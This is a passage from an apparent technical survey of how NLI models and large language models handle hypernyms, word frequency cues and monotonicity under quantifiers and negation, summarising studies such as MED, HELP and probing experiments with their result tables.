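Suppose "cod" occurs in 50 contexts and "fish" in 500, and they share 40. The score is 40/50 = 0.80 from "cod" to "fish" and 40/500 = 0.08 from "fish" to "cod", which correctly makes "fish" the hypernym. But the number of shared contexts is the same both ways, so the direction depends only on which word has more contexts, and common words generally have more than rare ones. *More than just Frequency?* (2021) tested such measures on English and German word pairs. The predictions of WeedsPrec and two other measures overlapped strongly with one another and correlated highly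 with word frequency. A fourth measure, SLQS, did not follow the other three.

### Classifiers that learned typical hypernyms

Another approach is to train a classifier on pairs of word vectors, each labelled by whether the first word entails the second. Many such classifiers scored well, but *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) found that they had mostly learned which words are typical hypernyms. A classifier given only the second word did nearly as well as one given both. When Levy and colleagues paired real hypernyms with the wrong words, such as "apple" with "animal", the classifiers accepted these pairs almost as often as the correct ones.

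For a linear classifier, simple algebra shows why. It multiplies each number in the two vectors by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x, y) = a · x + b · y

Each word adds its own amount to the score, regardless of the word it is paired with. Suppose the classifier accepts a pair when the score is above zero, and it accepts both "dog, animal" and "apple, fruit". The scores of the mismatched pairs "dog, fruit" and "apple, animal" have the same total, because they contain the same four contributions. At least one mismatched pair must therefore also score above zero, so the classifier wrongly accepts it.

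Testing on ordinary held-out pairs does not reveal the problem, because a classifier trained on "cat, animal" and "horse, animal" can get "dog, animal" right just by remembering that the answer is usually yes when the second word is "animal". To prevent this, researchers divide the words into two groups. They train only on pairs with both words in one group, test only on pairs with both words in the other, and discard mixed pairs. If a random quarter of the words is reserved for testing, about 56% of the pairs remain for training and 6% for testing, and 38% are discarded.

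*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to recognise hypernyms from BERT's representations. The probe was over 90% accurate when the hypernym was new but the other word had appeared in its training data. When both words were new, accuracy fell below 60%, close to chance.

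When the training and test sets share no words, a classifier can't rely on having memorised particular words, but it may still learn what general words have in common and accept any new word that looks general enough. Only testing it on mismatched pairs, in which the general word is unrelated to the specific one, reveals this problem.

### SNLI sentences with one word replaced

NLI models can have the same weakness even when it doesn't show in their benchmark scores. For *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". Most of the replacement words came from websites for English learners, in categories such as colours, drinks and countries. All of them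 occurred in SNLI's training data, so no model could fail because a word was new to it.

A program discarded replacements that created very rare word pairs, such as "Michael Syria" from "Michael Jordan". Three crowdworkers then checked each item, and Glockner and colleagues removed it if at least one worker found the sentence ungrammatical or incorrect. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1% on the remaining 8,193 items, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test.

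The table includes KIM, a version of ESIM that can look up word relations in WordNet, a large hand-made database of English words and their hypernyms, synonyms and opposites. It also includes a simple rule that labels each item by the WordNet relation between the old word and the new one. The BERT scores come from *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019), which also tests MT-DNN, a BERT model further trained on nine language tasks.

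| Model | Training data | SNLI test | One-word replacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| DAM | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| KIM | SNLI | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rule | None | Not tested | 85.8% |
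| BERT base | MultiNLI | Not tested | 92.2% |
| BERT large | MultiNLI | Not tested | 94.2% |
| MT-DNN large | MultiNLI | Not tested | 94.8% |

The models without WordNet lost between 22 and 33 points when trained on SNLI alone. KIM lost only five, although it beat ESIM by less than a point on SNLI itself. SNLI's test set evidently requires little of the knowledge that KIM gets from WordNet.

ESIM correctly labelled 96.1% of the items with replaced colours, which are common in SNLI's captions, but only 25.4% of those with countries and 3.3% of those with planets. Its accuracy depended on how often the training data contained a contradiction with the same two words. It was 40.2% for word pairs that never occurred this way, 70.6% for those that did one to four times, and 91.4% for those that did five to nine times. So ESIM could learn from a handful of examples that two words exclude each other,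 but it needed examples for each pair, and even a vocabulary of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs.

DAM, which kept its word vectors fixed during training, did worst on contradictions between words with similar vectors. It classified 46.2% of pairs correctly when the cosine between the two words' vectors was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when it was above 0.9. As with opposites, words like "Mexico" and "Peru" have such similar vectors that a model that matches similar words across the sentences treats them almost as the same word.

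The test's labels are uneven, with 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral items. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any model scored before BERT. The early models did badly because they often answered "entailment" when the sentences differed by a single word, as a model using the overlap shortcut would. Their high scores on synonyms, up to 99.7% for ESIM, probably have the same cause.

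BERT's scores are a real advance, and Chien and Kalita attribute them mostly to its training on a huge amount of ordinary text. The larger BERT was only two points better than the smaller one here but far better on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS, which suggests that simple word knowledge needs a smaller network than grammar does. The comparison with ESIM is not exact, because the BERT models were trained on MultiNLI, while ESIM's best score comes from training on both datasets. The test also provides little evidence about hypernyms. About nine in ten of the 982 entailments are in the synonym category, and the 47 neutral items are far too few to show whether a model wrongly infers "champagne" from "wine". MoNLI, a later challenge set that replaces words with their hypernyms or hyponyms, provides better evidence on the direction of entailment, and BERT scored high on its sentences without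 negation.

### Answering from remembered facts

Large language models learn both facts and word meanings from their training text, and a correct answer may come from either. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but a model could get this right because it learned in training that Google owns YouTube, without using the relation between buying and owning.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, separated the two possibilities for LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, leading models of 2022 and 2023. They used pairs of short statements about the same two people, places or things, where one statement entails the other but not the reverse. For example, if whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol, then it contains alcohol, but it could contain alcohol without consisting chiefly of it. They also asked each model whether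 the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested, meaning that something like it had probably occurred in the training text.

They then replaced the verb phrase of every premise with a random one. The premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", but the hypothesis was still that Bush is a politician from Texas. In a manual check, 86.6% of the new premises did not entail their hypotheses and 9.6% did by accident. All three models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when the hypothesis was attested (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

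Changing the names also had a large effect, although it does not affect whether the inference is valid. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of apples" entails "Helsinki exports apples". GPT-3.5 found 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and 55.3% with very common ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that names work like an index to the model's memory, and that frequent exposure to a name makes new inferences about it harder.

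They also compared items where the attested answer happens to be right with items where it is wrong. In the table, a random classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Real names, memory gives the right label | Real names, memory gives the wrong label | Placeholders, right label | Placeholders, wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
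| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With real names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were barely better than chance when the answer based on memorised information was wrong. Hiding the names helped, though GPT-3.5 still did badly. The wording of the task may explain part of the effect, since a question like "Given this, is it true that…?" could invite an answer based on general knowledge. But McKenna and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore memorised information made little difference.

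The attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only shortcut but has a different cause. According to *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), the bias comes from training on ordinary text, while the shortcut comes from artefacts in NLI data. Removing artefacts from a dataset would therefore leave the attestation bias in place. Fine-tuned models can have both. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) found unusually strong artefacts in inferences valid in only one direction, on which a hypothesis-only classifier scored 48.9 out of 100. The full classifiers were much better at inferences that hold in both directions.

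### Word frequency as a guide to generality

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias in inferences about placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y", which models cannot judge from memory. They estimated how common each verb phrase was from its frequency in Google's collection of books. With placeholders and random premises, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's.

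The cue works because general words tend to be more common. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, checked this for verbs in WordNet, such as "whisper" and its hypernym "talk". On their frequency scale, hypernyms averaged 12.18 and hyponyms 4.13. The same pattern occurs in NLI data. In the test set of one-verb statements used by McKenna and colleagues, verb frequency in entailments averaged 10.0 in the premise and 24.3 in the hypothesis. In MultiNLI the figures were 69.3 and 72.7, so frequency would help a model much less there.

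Cheng and colleagues then split the one-verb items according to whether frequency pointed to the right label. They tested several models before and after fine-tuning them on inferences that are logically valid but contrary to fact. The table gives the area under the curve, which is higher when a model's confidence better separates valid inferences from invalid ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning, frequency right | Before fine-tuning, frequency wrong | After fine-tuning, frequency right | After fine-tuning, frequency wrong |
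| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled version) | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning raised Mistral's score by 18 points on items where frequency gives the right answer and by less than two points on the others. The two 8B models also improved only where frequency helped, and the 70B model hardly changed. If fine-tuning had taught the models what the verbs mean, their scores should have risen on both kinds of item. These scores mostly show that the models' ability to reason from common words to rare ones stayed the same, although Cheng and colleagues write that fine-tuning reduces it.

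Frequency is a partly valid signal. When two words are related, the more common one is more likely to be the more general, although there are exceptions, such as "dog", which is more common than "mammal". But frequency does not indicate whether the words are related. "Whisper" is rarer than "eat", but whispering does not entail eating. The random-premise experiment shows that models use frequency even when the words are unrelated, so it is a shortcut even though it is based on a real fact about language.

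The frequency-reversed scores are weaker evidence on their own. When an inference holds in only one direction, swapping the two sentences changes both the correct label and the label that frequency suggests. Both orders of a word pair therefore fall on the same side of the split, and the two sides contain different words. Pairs whose specific word is more common than the general one may be harder for other reasons, such as the common word having several meanings. The random-premise test avoids this problem because none of its premises are meant to entail their hypotheses.

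### Probing for hypernyms and their direction

A model may also answer wrongly because it represents the relation but fails to use it. Diera and Scherp tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and two much smaller models represent such relations. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into sentences like "The word A relates to B". They then trained a probe to predict the relation from the model's activations, with no word shared between training and test.

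In the best layer of Llama 3.1, the probe correctly classified 98% of opposites, 84% of pairs whose second word was a hyponym of the first, 75% of those whose second word was a hypernym, and 74% of synonyms. Guessing would give 20%. Hyponyms were also classified more accurately than hypernyms in the smaller models.

To test for direction, Diera and Scherp swapped the two words, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and the reverse. With only these two relations and unrelated pairs in the test, probe accuracy on Llama 3.1 fell from 88% to 81% for the original hypernym pairs and from 89% to 65% for the original hyponym pairs. On the smaller models, it fell by 8 or 9 points for hypernym pairs and by 24 to 29 for hyponym pairs. The correct answer for a swapped hyponym pair is "hypernym", so the larger drop occurred where the probe should have recognised hypernyms. This makes Diera and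 Scherp's conclusion that models favour hypernymy doubtful. It is clearer that the probe's success depended partly on word order, which it should not if the model represented direction fully.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues set a much stricter test for the same Llama model. They took the two words from separate sentences of ordinary text, so the model never processed them together. Their probe gives each relation r its own table of weights, W, and computes

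score(x, y) = xᵀ W y

This formula depends on how the two words combine, unlike a linear classifier's score, and it can change when x and y are swapped, unlike cosine similarity. Cao, Yamada and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the probe predicted the right relation in both orders. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on random numbers. On this scale, where a perfect representation would approach 1, Llama 3.1 scored 0.18 for hypernyms and 0.17 for hyponyms, and two other language models scored 0.13 or less.

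They also trained the probe on direct hypernyms alone, such as "robin" and "bird", and tested it on indirect ones, such as "robin" and "animal". Its scores fell as the number of steps between the words grew, and at nine steps they were no better than the random probe's.

The two studies used different scores and sets of relations, so their figures are not directly comparable. Their results are compatible if a model computes much of the relation when it processes both words together and stores little of it in each word's representation. An NLI model processes both words together, so for inference the weak result on separate sentences matters less than the dependence on word order.

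### Definitions instead of words

A test can also hide the words, which makes it harder for a model to rely on how often they occur, alone or together. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, gave 17 language models pairs of dictionary definitions, such as those of "bird" and "animal", after removing any definition that contained the word it defined. The model had to choose among hypernym, hyponym, whole, part and opposite, and an answer counted only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders. The scores below are F1 for hypernym pairs, averaged over definitions in five languages.

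| Model | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Classifier trained on the definitions | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Random choice | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With no examples in the prompt, the 17 models, many of them small, were right in both orders for an average of only 22% of hypernym pairs. For another 39%, they were right in only one order. In about two thirds of those cases, the model gave the same answer both times, as if "bird" were a kind of "animal" and "animal" a kind of "bird". Sensitivity to input order would not explain this, since the answer should have changed with the order and did not. When a model was consistent but wrong about a hypernym pair, it most often called the two words opposites.

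The best models can clearly identify the direction of entailment in many cases, and they might do better with extended reasoning. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka switched it off for every model and required a single-digit answer. They did not test people, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the definitions. WordNet's definitions can be short and vague, and a reader may not always be able to tell from two of them which thing is a kind of the other.

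## How quantifiers and negation set the direction of an inference

Every dog is an animal, so "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark". With "no", the inference runs from the general word to the specific one, so "No animals bark" entails "No dogs bark". The direction therefore depends on the word's position in the sentence as well as on which word is more general. A true sentence stays true when a word in an upward position is replaced with a more general one, or when a word in a downward position is replaced with a more specific one.

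Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, state this compactly. They write p(x) for a sentence with a gap, such as "I ate some x for breakfast", and a ⊑ b for "all a are b":

p is upward: if a ⊑ b, then p(a) entails p(b)

p is downward: if a ⊑ b, then p(b) entails p(a)

Whole phrases follow the same rules as single words. Adding an adjective, a relative clause or another term with "and" makes a phrase more specific. For example, fewer people sing and dance than sing. Deleting a modifier or adding an alternative with "or" makes a phrase more general.

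### The rule for each quantifier

A quantifier relates two sets, which linguists call its arguments. In "Every dog barks", the first is the set of dogs and the second is the set of things that bark.

| Quantifier | The sentence is true if | First argument | Second argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every, all | the first set lies entirely within the second | Downward | Upward |
| some | the sets share at least one member | Upward | Upward |
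| no | the sets share no member | Downward | Downward |
| exactly three | the sets share three members | Neither | Neither |

The directions follow from the conditions in the second column. If all dogs bark, then all puppies bark and all dogs make a noise, because puppies are a subset of dogs and things that bark are a subset of things that make a noise. "Some dogs bark" is true if at least one dog barks, and enlarging either set cannot remove that dog. "No dogs bark" is true if the two sets don't overlap, and shrinking either set cannot create an overlap. With "exactly three", enlarging a set might add a fourth barking dog and shrinking one might remove one of the three, so neither change is guaranteed to keep the sentence true.

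Many other words create downward positions, including "not", "never", "without", "rarely" and "deny". A clause that begins with "if" is also downward. Linguists still disagree about a few words, as *Selection Shapes the Boundary* notes for "only" and "many". "Only Ann drank wine" seems to entail "Only Ann drank champagne", but the inference fails if Ann didn't drink champagne.

### One sentence, then the same sentence after "when"

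One example in the 2019 paper that introduced MED, the main test set for this kind of reasoning, has the premise "Every person bought a movie ticket". The first argument of "every" is downward, so the narrower term "young person" can replace "person". The second argument is upward, so the broader term "ticket" can replace "movie ticket". The premise therefore entails "Every young person bought a ticket".

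A "when" that means "whenever" reverses both directions of inference for "every". "When every young person bought a ticket, that shop was open" entails "When every person bought a movie ticket, that shop was open", because whenever every person bought a movie ticket, every young person bought a ticket. "Not" has the same effect, so "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner".

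To find the direction of any position, one can write + for each upward operator above it and − for each downward one, then multiply the signs.

| Position | Signs | Product | Allowed change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "person", in the plain sentence | every − | − | More specific |
| "bought a movie ticket", in the plain sentence | every + | + | More general |
| "young person", after "when" | when −, every − | + | More general |
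| "bought a ticket", after "when" | when −, every + | − | More specific |

A position is upward if an even number of downward operators apply to it, and downward if the number is odd. To find the direction, a model therefore has to work out which operators apply to the position and how many of them are downward, not just check whether the sentence contains a negative word.

This approach is called natural logic, because it draws inferences from ordinary sentences without translating them into formulas. Johan van Benthem studied monotonicity in language in the 1980s, and Víctor Sánchez-Valencia developed a calculus for it in 1991. In 2009 Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning extended the method beyond replacing words with more general or more specific ones. Their system turns the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time, labels each edit with a relation such as entailment or exclusion,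 and combines these relations to determine how the premise relates to the hypothesis.

### How crowdworkers wrote MED

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) introduced the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* They took sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, an annotated collection, and used a program to calculate the direction of each phrase. Crowdworkers saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and replaced that phrase with something more specific in three ways, for example by adding a modifier or choosing a hyponym. The workers did not need to know about monotonicity, and because they changed only one phrase, they had less room for the habits that left so many cues in SNLI.

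This produced 15,339 hypotheses. The labels came from the calculation, because narrowing a downward phrase gives an entailment and narrowing an upward phrase gives a non-entailment. Three other workers then judged each pair as entailment, non-entailment or unnatural.

All three agreed with the calculated label on only 3,354 pairs, or 22%, and none of them did on about 3,650. These counts mean that a single judgement matched the calculated label about 49% of the time. Many of the mismatches may have been "unnatural" verdicts on sentences like "Tom doesn't live in yes", so people were not necessarily reasoning wrongly half the time. All three agreed with the label on 28% of the downward pairs and 15% of the upward ones. Every downward pair at this stage was an entailment and every upward pair a non-entailment, so this difference may only reflect that people were more willing to accept an inference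 than to reject one, not that downward reasoning is easier.

Yanaka and colleagues kept only the unanimous pairs. The human standard in this part of MED is therefore agreement between logic and three readers on the clearest fifth of the candidates. A model that fails on these items can't be excused by doubtful labels. But a perfect score would not show that it judges as people do on the other four fifths, where people often did not give the calculated answer themselves. (Whether downward words also make annotators disagree more in ordinary NLI data is the subject of *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026).)

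The team swapped premise and hypothesis in many of the pairs to create items with the opposite label, which brought the crowdsourced part to 4,068. It added 1,314 items from linguistics publications and two older test sets. MED has 5,382 pairs in all:

| Direction | Entailment | Non-entailment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upward | 628 | 1,192 | 1,820 |
| Downward | 2,072 | 1,198 | 3,270 |
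| Non-monotone | 15 | 277 | 292 |

### Better upward, worse downward

Yanaka and colleagues tested models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The majority baseline in the table uses the more frequent label for each direction.

| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward | All of MED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority baseline | None | 65.5% | 63.3% | 50.4% |
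| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% | 54.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| DAM | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% | 51.4% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% | 48.0% |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 44.7% |

Every model scored below the majority baseline on downward items. A model that treated every position as upward would get nearly all upward items right and nearly all downward items wrong. BERT trained on MultiNLI comes close to this pattern, and its 22.8% accuracy on downward items is far too low to be the result of guessing.

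KIM, which can look up word relations in WordNet, was much the best of the SNLI-trained models on upward inferences and the worst on downward ones. A model that treats champagne as a kind of wine but doesn't reverse the inference after "no" will confidently give the wrong answer about "No one drank wine". The frequency cue described by Cheng and colleagues causes the same error, because it favours inferences from specific to general, which are valid only in upward positions.

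Models had little chance to learn the downward rule from MultiNLI's training set. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in its 392,702 pairs. About 1,700 pairs contain "no" or "never" in both sentences, but most are not downward inferences. People writing freely seldom produce a hypothesis like "No horse racing is allowed on the Range" for the premise "No racin' on the Range".

The word "few" caused many of the failures. "Few" is downward and "a few" is upward, so "Few of the books had typical readers" and "A few of the books had typical readers" support inferences in opposite directions. Of the 394 items that all the models failed, 148 were downward inferences with "few". When the team replaced "few" with "a few", or deleted it, BERT gave the same answers as before.

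### Adding 36,000 examples

The same team had built a training set, *HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019), to find out whether the training data or the models were to blame. A program found the quantifiers and negations in parsed sentences and calculated the direction of each argument. It then replaced a word with a hypernym or hyponym from WordNet, or deleted a modifier, and used the monotonicity rules to label the pair formed by the original and changed sentences. Swapping the two sentences gave a second pair. HELP has about 36,000 pairs, of which 21,192 are downward and 7,784 upward. In a sample of 500 pairs, 146 were unnatural. One contained "You have no driving happening", in which "happening" had replaced "experience".

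An early test used 30 upward and 30 downward items from a small expert-written set. It was scored by a correlation that is 100 for perfect answers, 0 for chance and −100 for answers that are always wrong. After training on MultiNLI alone, BERT scored 50.4 on upward items and −67.5 on downward ones. Adding HELP to the training data raised these scores to 67.0 and 29.8 and left accuracy on MultiNLI almost unchanged. Adding instead about 500,000 artificial pairs with several quantifiers, but no words replaced by hypernyms or hyponyms, raised BERT's downward score only to −49.3 and lowered its MultiNLI accuracy by five to six points.

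On the much larger MED, HELP raised BERT's downward accuracy from 22.8% to 70.3% but lowered its upward accuracy from 82.7% to 76.0%. The breakdown by item type shows more clearly what BERT had learned.

| Type of item in MED | Example of a valid inference | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upward, with "and" | "Tom sang and danced", so Tom sang | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Downward, with "or" | "Tom didn't sing or dance", so he didn't dance | 80.4% | 40.6% |
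| Upward, with "or" | "Every man sang", so every man sang or danced | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Downward, with "and" | "Tom didn't sing", so he didn't sing and dance | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| Upward because two downward operators cancel out | "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", so every cook who is not a man ran | 74.2% | 28.7% |
| Downward, with a conditional | "If it is fine, we'll go", so if it is fine and warm, we'll go | 15.8% | 20.0% |

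The valid inference shortens the sentence in the first two rows and lengthens it in the next two. Before training on HELP, BERT did well on the first pair and badly on the second, as one would expect if it followed a rule that deleting words preserves truth and adding them doesn't. This rule is closely related to the overlap shortcut that HANS exposed. Training on HELP weakened the rule but did not replace it with a correct one, since BERT still scored near or below 40% on three of the four types.

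In the fifth row, where two downward operators cancel out, training on HELP lowered BERT's score from 74.2% to 28.7%. This suggests that BERT had learned to reverse the direction of inference whenever a downward operator appeared, regardless of how many there were. The earlier score doesn't show that BERT could account for the number of operators, because a model that treats everything as upward also gets these items right by accident.

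Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on up to 5,000 HELP examples in one direction only. As the number of upward examples grew, BERT improved on upward items and got worse on downward ones, and the reverse happened with downward examples. They concluded that accuracy depends on which direction is more common in training. This is a somewhat unfair test, because "always downward" fits a purely downward training set perfectly. Mixed data is a better test because it contains evidence that the quantifier matters. With 5,000 examples in varying proportions, BERT did better on downward items than on upward ones once downward examples made up more than half. A model that had learned how the quantifier sets the direction should not depend so heavily on the proportions.

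Some of the gain from HELP may also come from familiar sentences, since HELP and the crowdsourced part of MED draw on the same collection. HELP raised BERT's overall accuracy from 40.9% to 74.3% on the crowdsourced items, but only from 56.6% to 63.3% on items from linguistics publications.

A better balance of training examples can avoid the trade-off between the directions. In *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, Chen (2021) used a network that combines words according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Trained on HELP alone, it scored 55.7% on upward items and 72.6% on downward ones. When Chen added a fifth of MultiNLI, which is mostly upward, the scores rose to 81.4% and 74.5%.

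### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who understands "no" can use it with any noun and any kind of replacement. In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) tested whether models can do the same. They generated the sentences so that they could control which combinations of quantifier and replacement appeared in training. They used four upward quantifiers, such as "some" and "at least three", four downward ones, such as "no" and "at most three", and seven kinds of replacement.

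In the hardest version, the training data paired one quantifier with every kind of replacement but the others with only one kind. For example, a model might learn how adjectives work from "Some small dogs ran, so some dogs ran" and how "no" works from "No animals ran, so no dogs ran". The test then combined the two, as in "No dogs ran, so no small dogs ran". BERT scored about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, while two networks without BERT's earlier training on ordinary text did no better than chance. After BERT was also trained on one more upward and one more downward quantifier with every kind of replacement, it scored 100% on the rest.

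The models' apparent generalisation depended on sentence structure. Putting an adverb first, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", significantly reduced every model's accuracy, although the adverb has no bearing on the inference. The drop was larger when the test sentences differed more from the training sentences. Yanaka and colleagues suspect that the models relied on what came at the beginning of the sentence.

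Relative clauses were harder. "Some animals which chased some dogs ran" has one clause inside another, and embedding further clauses increases the sentence's depth. The table shows BERT's accuracy when the training and test sentences differed in depth, where depth 1 means no embedded clause.

| Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
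| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
| Only 3 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

BERT did fairly well with one extra level of embedding, though its results varied by about ten points between runs, and it was close to chance with two. People also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so the last row is the stronger evidence. A BERT model that was perfect on sentences with two embedded clauses did no better than chance on "Some dogs ran, so some animals ran". The short sentence is one of the parts that make up the longer ones, so the model was not working out the direction of the inference from the parts.

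### Teaching the direction as a separate task

Rozanova and colleagues tried to teach models the missing step directly. They took the sentences in HELP, replaced the phrase that varied with "x", and labelled each result as upward or downward. "Some x are allergic to wheat" is upward, and "There were no x today" is downward. After training on these, BERT and RoBERTa classified new sentences with F1 scores between 96.5% and 98.1%. The researchers then trained the models on HELP's inferences to see whether the first round of training helped.

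| RoBERTa's training after MultiNLI | MED upward | MED downward | MultiNLI matched | SNLI test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.1% | 25.8% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| HELP | 64.5% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| Direction of contexts, then HELP | 65.2% | 85.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% |

The extra task made hardly any difference on MED, though it reduced the damage to performance on SNLI. A model can evidently learn to name the direction of a context without using that knowledge when it judges an inference. HELP's contexts may also be too simple to prepare a model for MED, which combines operators in more complicated ways. On MoNLI, a simpler set whose only downward operator is "not", RoBERTa reached 97% or more in both directions.

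BERT seemed to benefit more, with its accuracy on downward inferences rising from 72.4% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on upward inferences fell from 43.4% to 32.6%. These figures are hard to trust because the initial BERT model scored only 40.8% on SNLI's test set, where BERT normally reaches about 90%. The low score suggests that the labels got mixed up.

Training on HELP lowered RoBERTa's MultiNLI score by more than 11 points here, but barely lowered BERT's in the earlier study. The order of training probably explains the difference. Yanaka and colleagues mixed HELP with MultiNLI, whereas Rozanova and colleagues trained on HELP afterwards, which could have erased some of what RoBERTa had already learned.

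### Large language models

The first large language models tested on items from MED did poorly. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) tested several of them on 100 entailments from the set. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 did best, with 70% right, and all the models other than GPT-4 scored far below 50%. An earlier version of GPT-4 did worse than the June version when the correct answer was entailment, but better when the correct answer was neutral. The two versions may therefore have differed more in how readily they answered "entailment" than in how well they handled quantifiers.

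Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine related abilities, such as learning what a quantifier means. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) reports that neural networks learn a quantifier more easily the more monotone it is, so "at least 4" should be easier than "at least 6 or at most 2". Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, looked for a difference between upward and downward monotone quantifiers. Each prompt gave 20 solved examples of the form "Alice has 5 of the 10 boxes. Does Alice have the desired quantity?" and the model had to work out what "the desired quantity" meant.

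| Model | "More than half", hidden | "Less than half", hidden | "More than half", stated | "Less than half", stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 13B | 77.2% | 41.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 90.6% | 44.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| K2 65B | 92.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

The models learned the upward quantifier much better, but most of the gap disappeared when the prompt stated the meaning outright. Wang suggests that "less than half" is harder to learn because it contains a hidden negation. The wording may also be responsible, since having "the desired quantity" normally means having enough, which favours "more than". Replacing "desired" with a made-up word would distinguish between the two explanations.

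In *Immediate Inference*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out how statements with "all", "no", "some" and "some … not" relate to one another when the nouns stay the same. Given that all S are P, for example, it is true that some S are P and false that no S are P. For each of the twelve inferences, a model could answer true, false or undetermined. The last column averages the eight inferences not listed separately.

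| Model | From "all" to "some" | From "all" to "no" | From "no" to "some … not" | From "no" to "all" | Other eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 38.0% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.6% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 100% | 18.2% | 82.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 73.3% | 41.6% | 87.4% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 84% |

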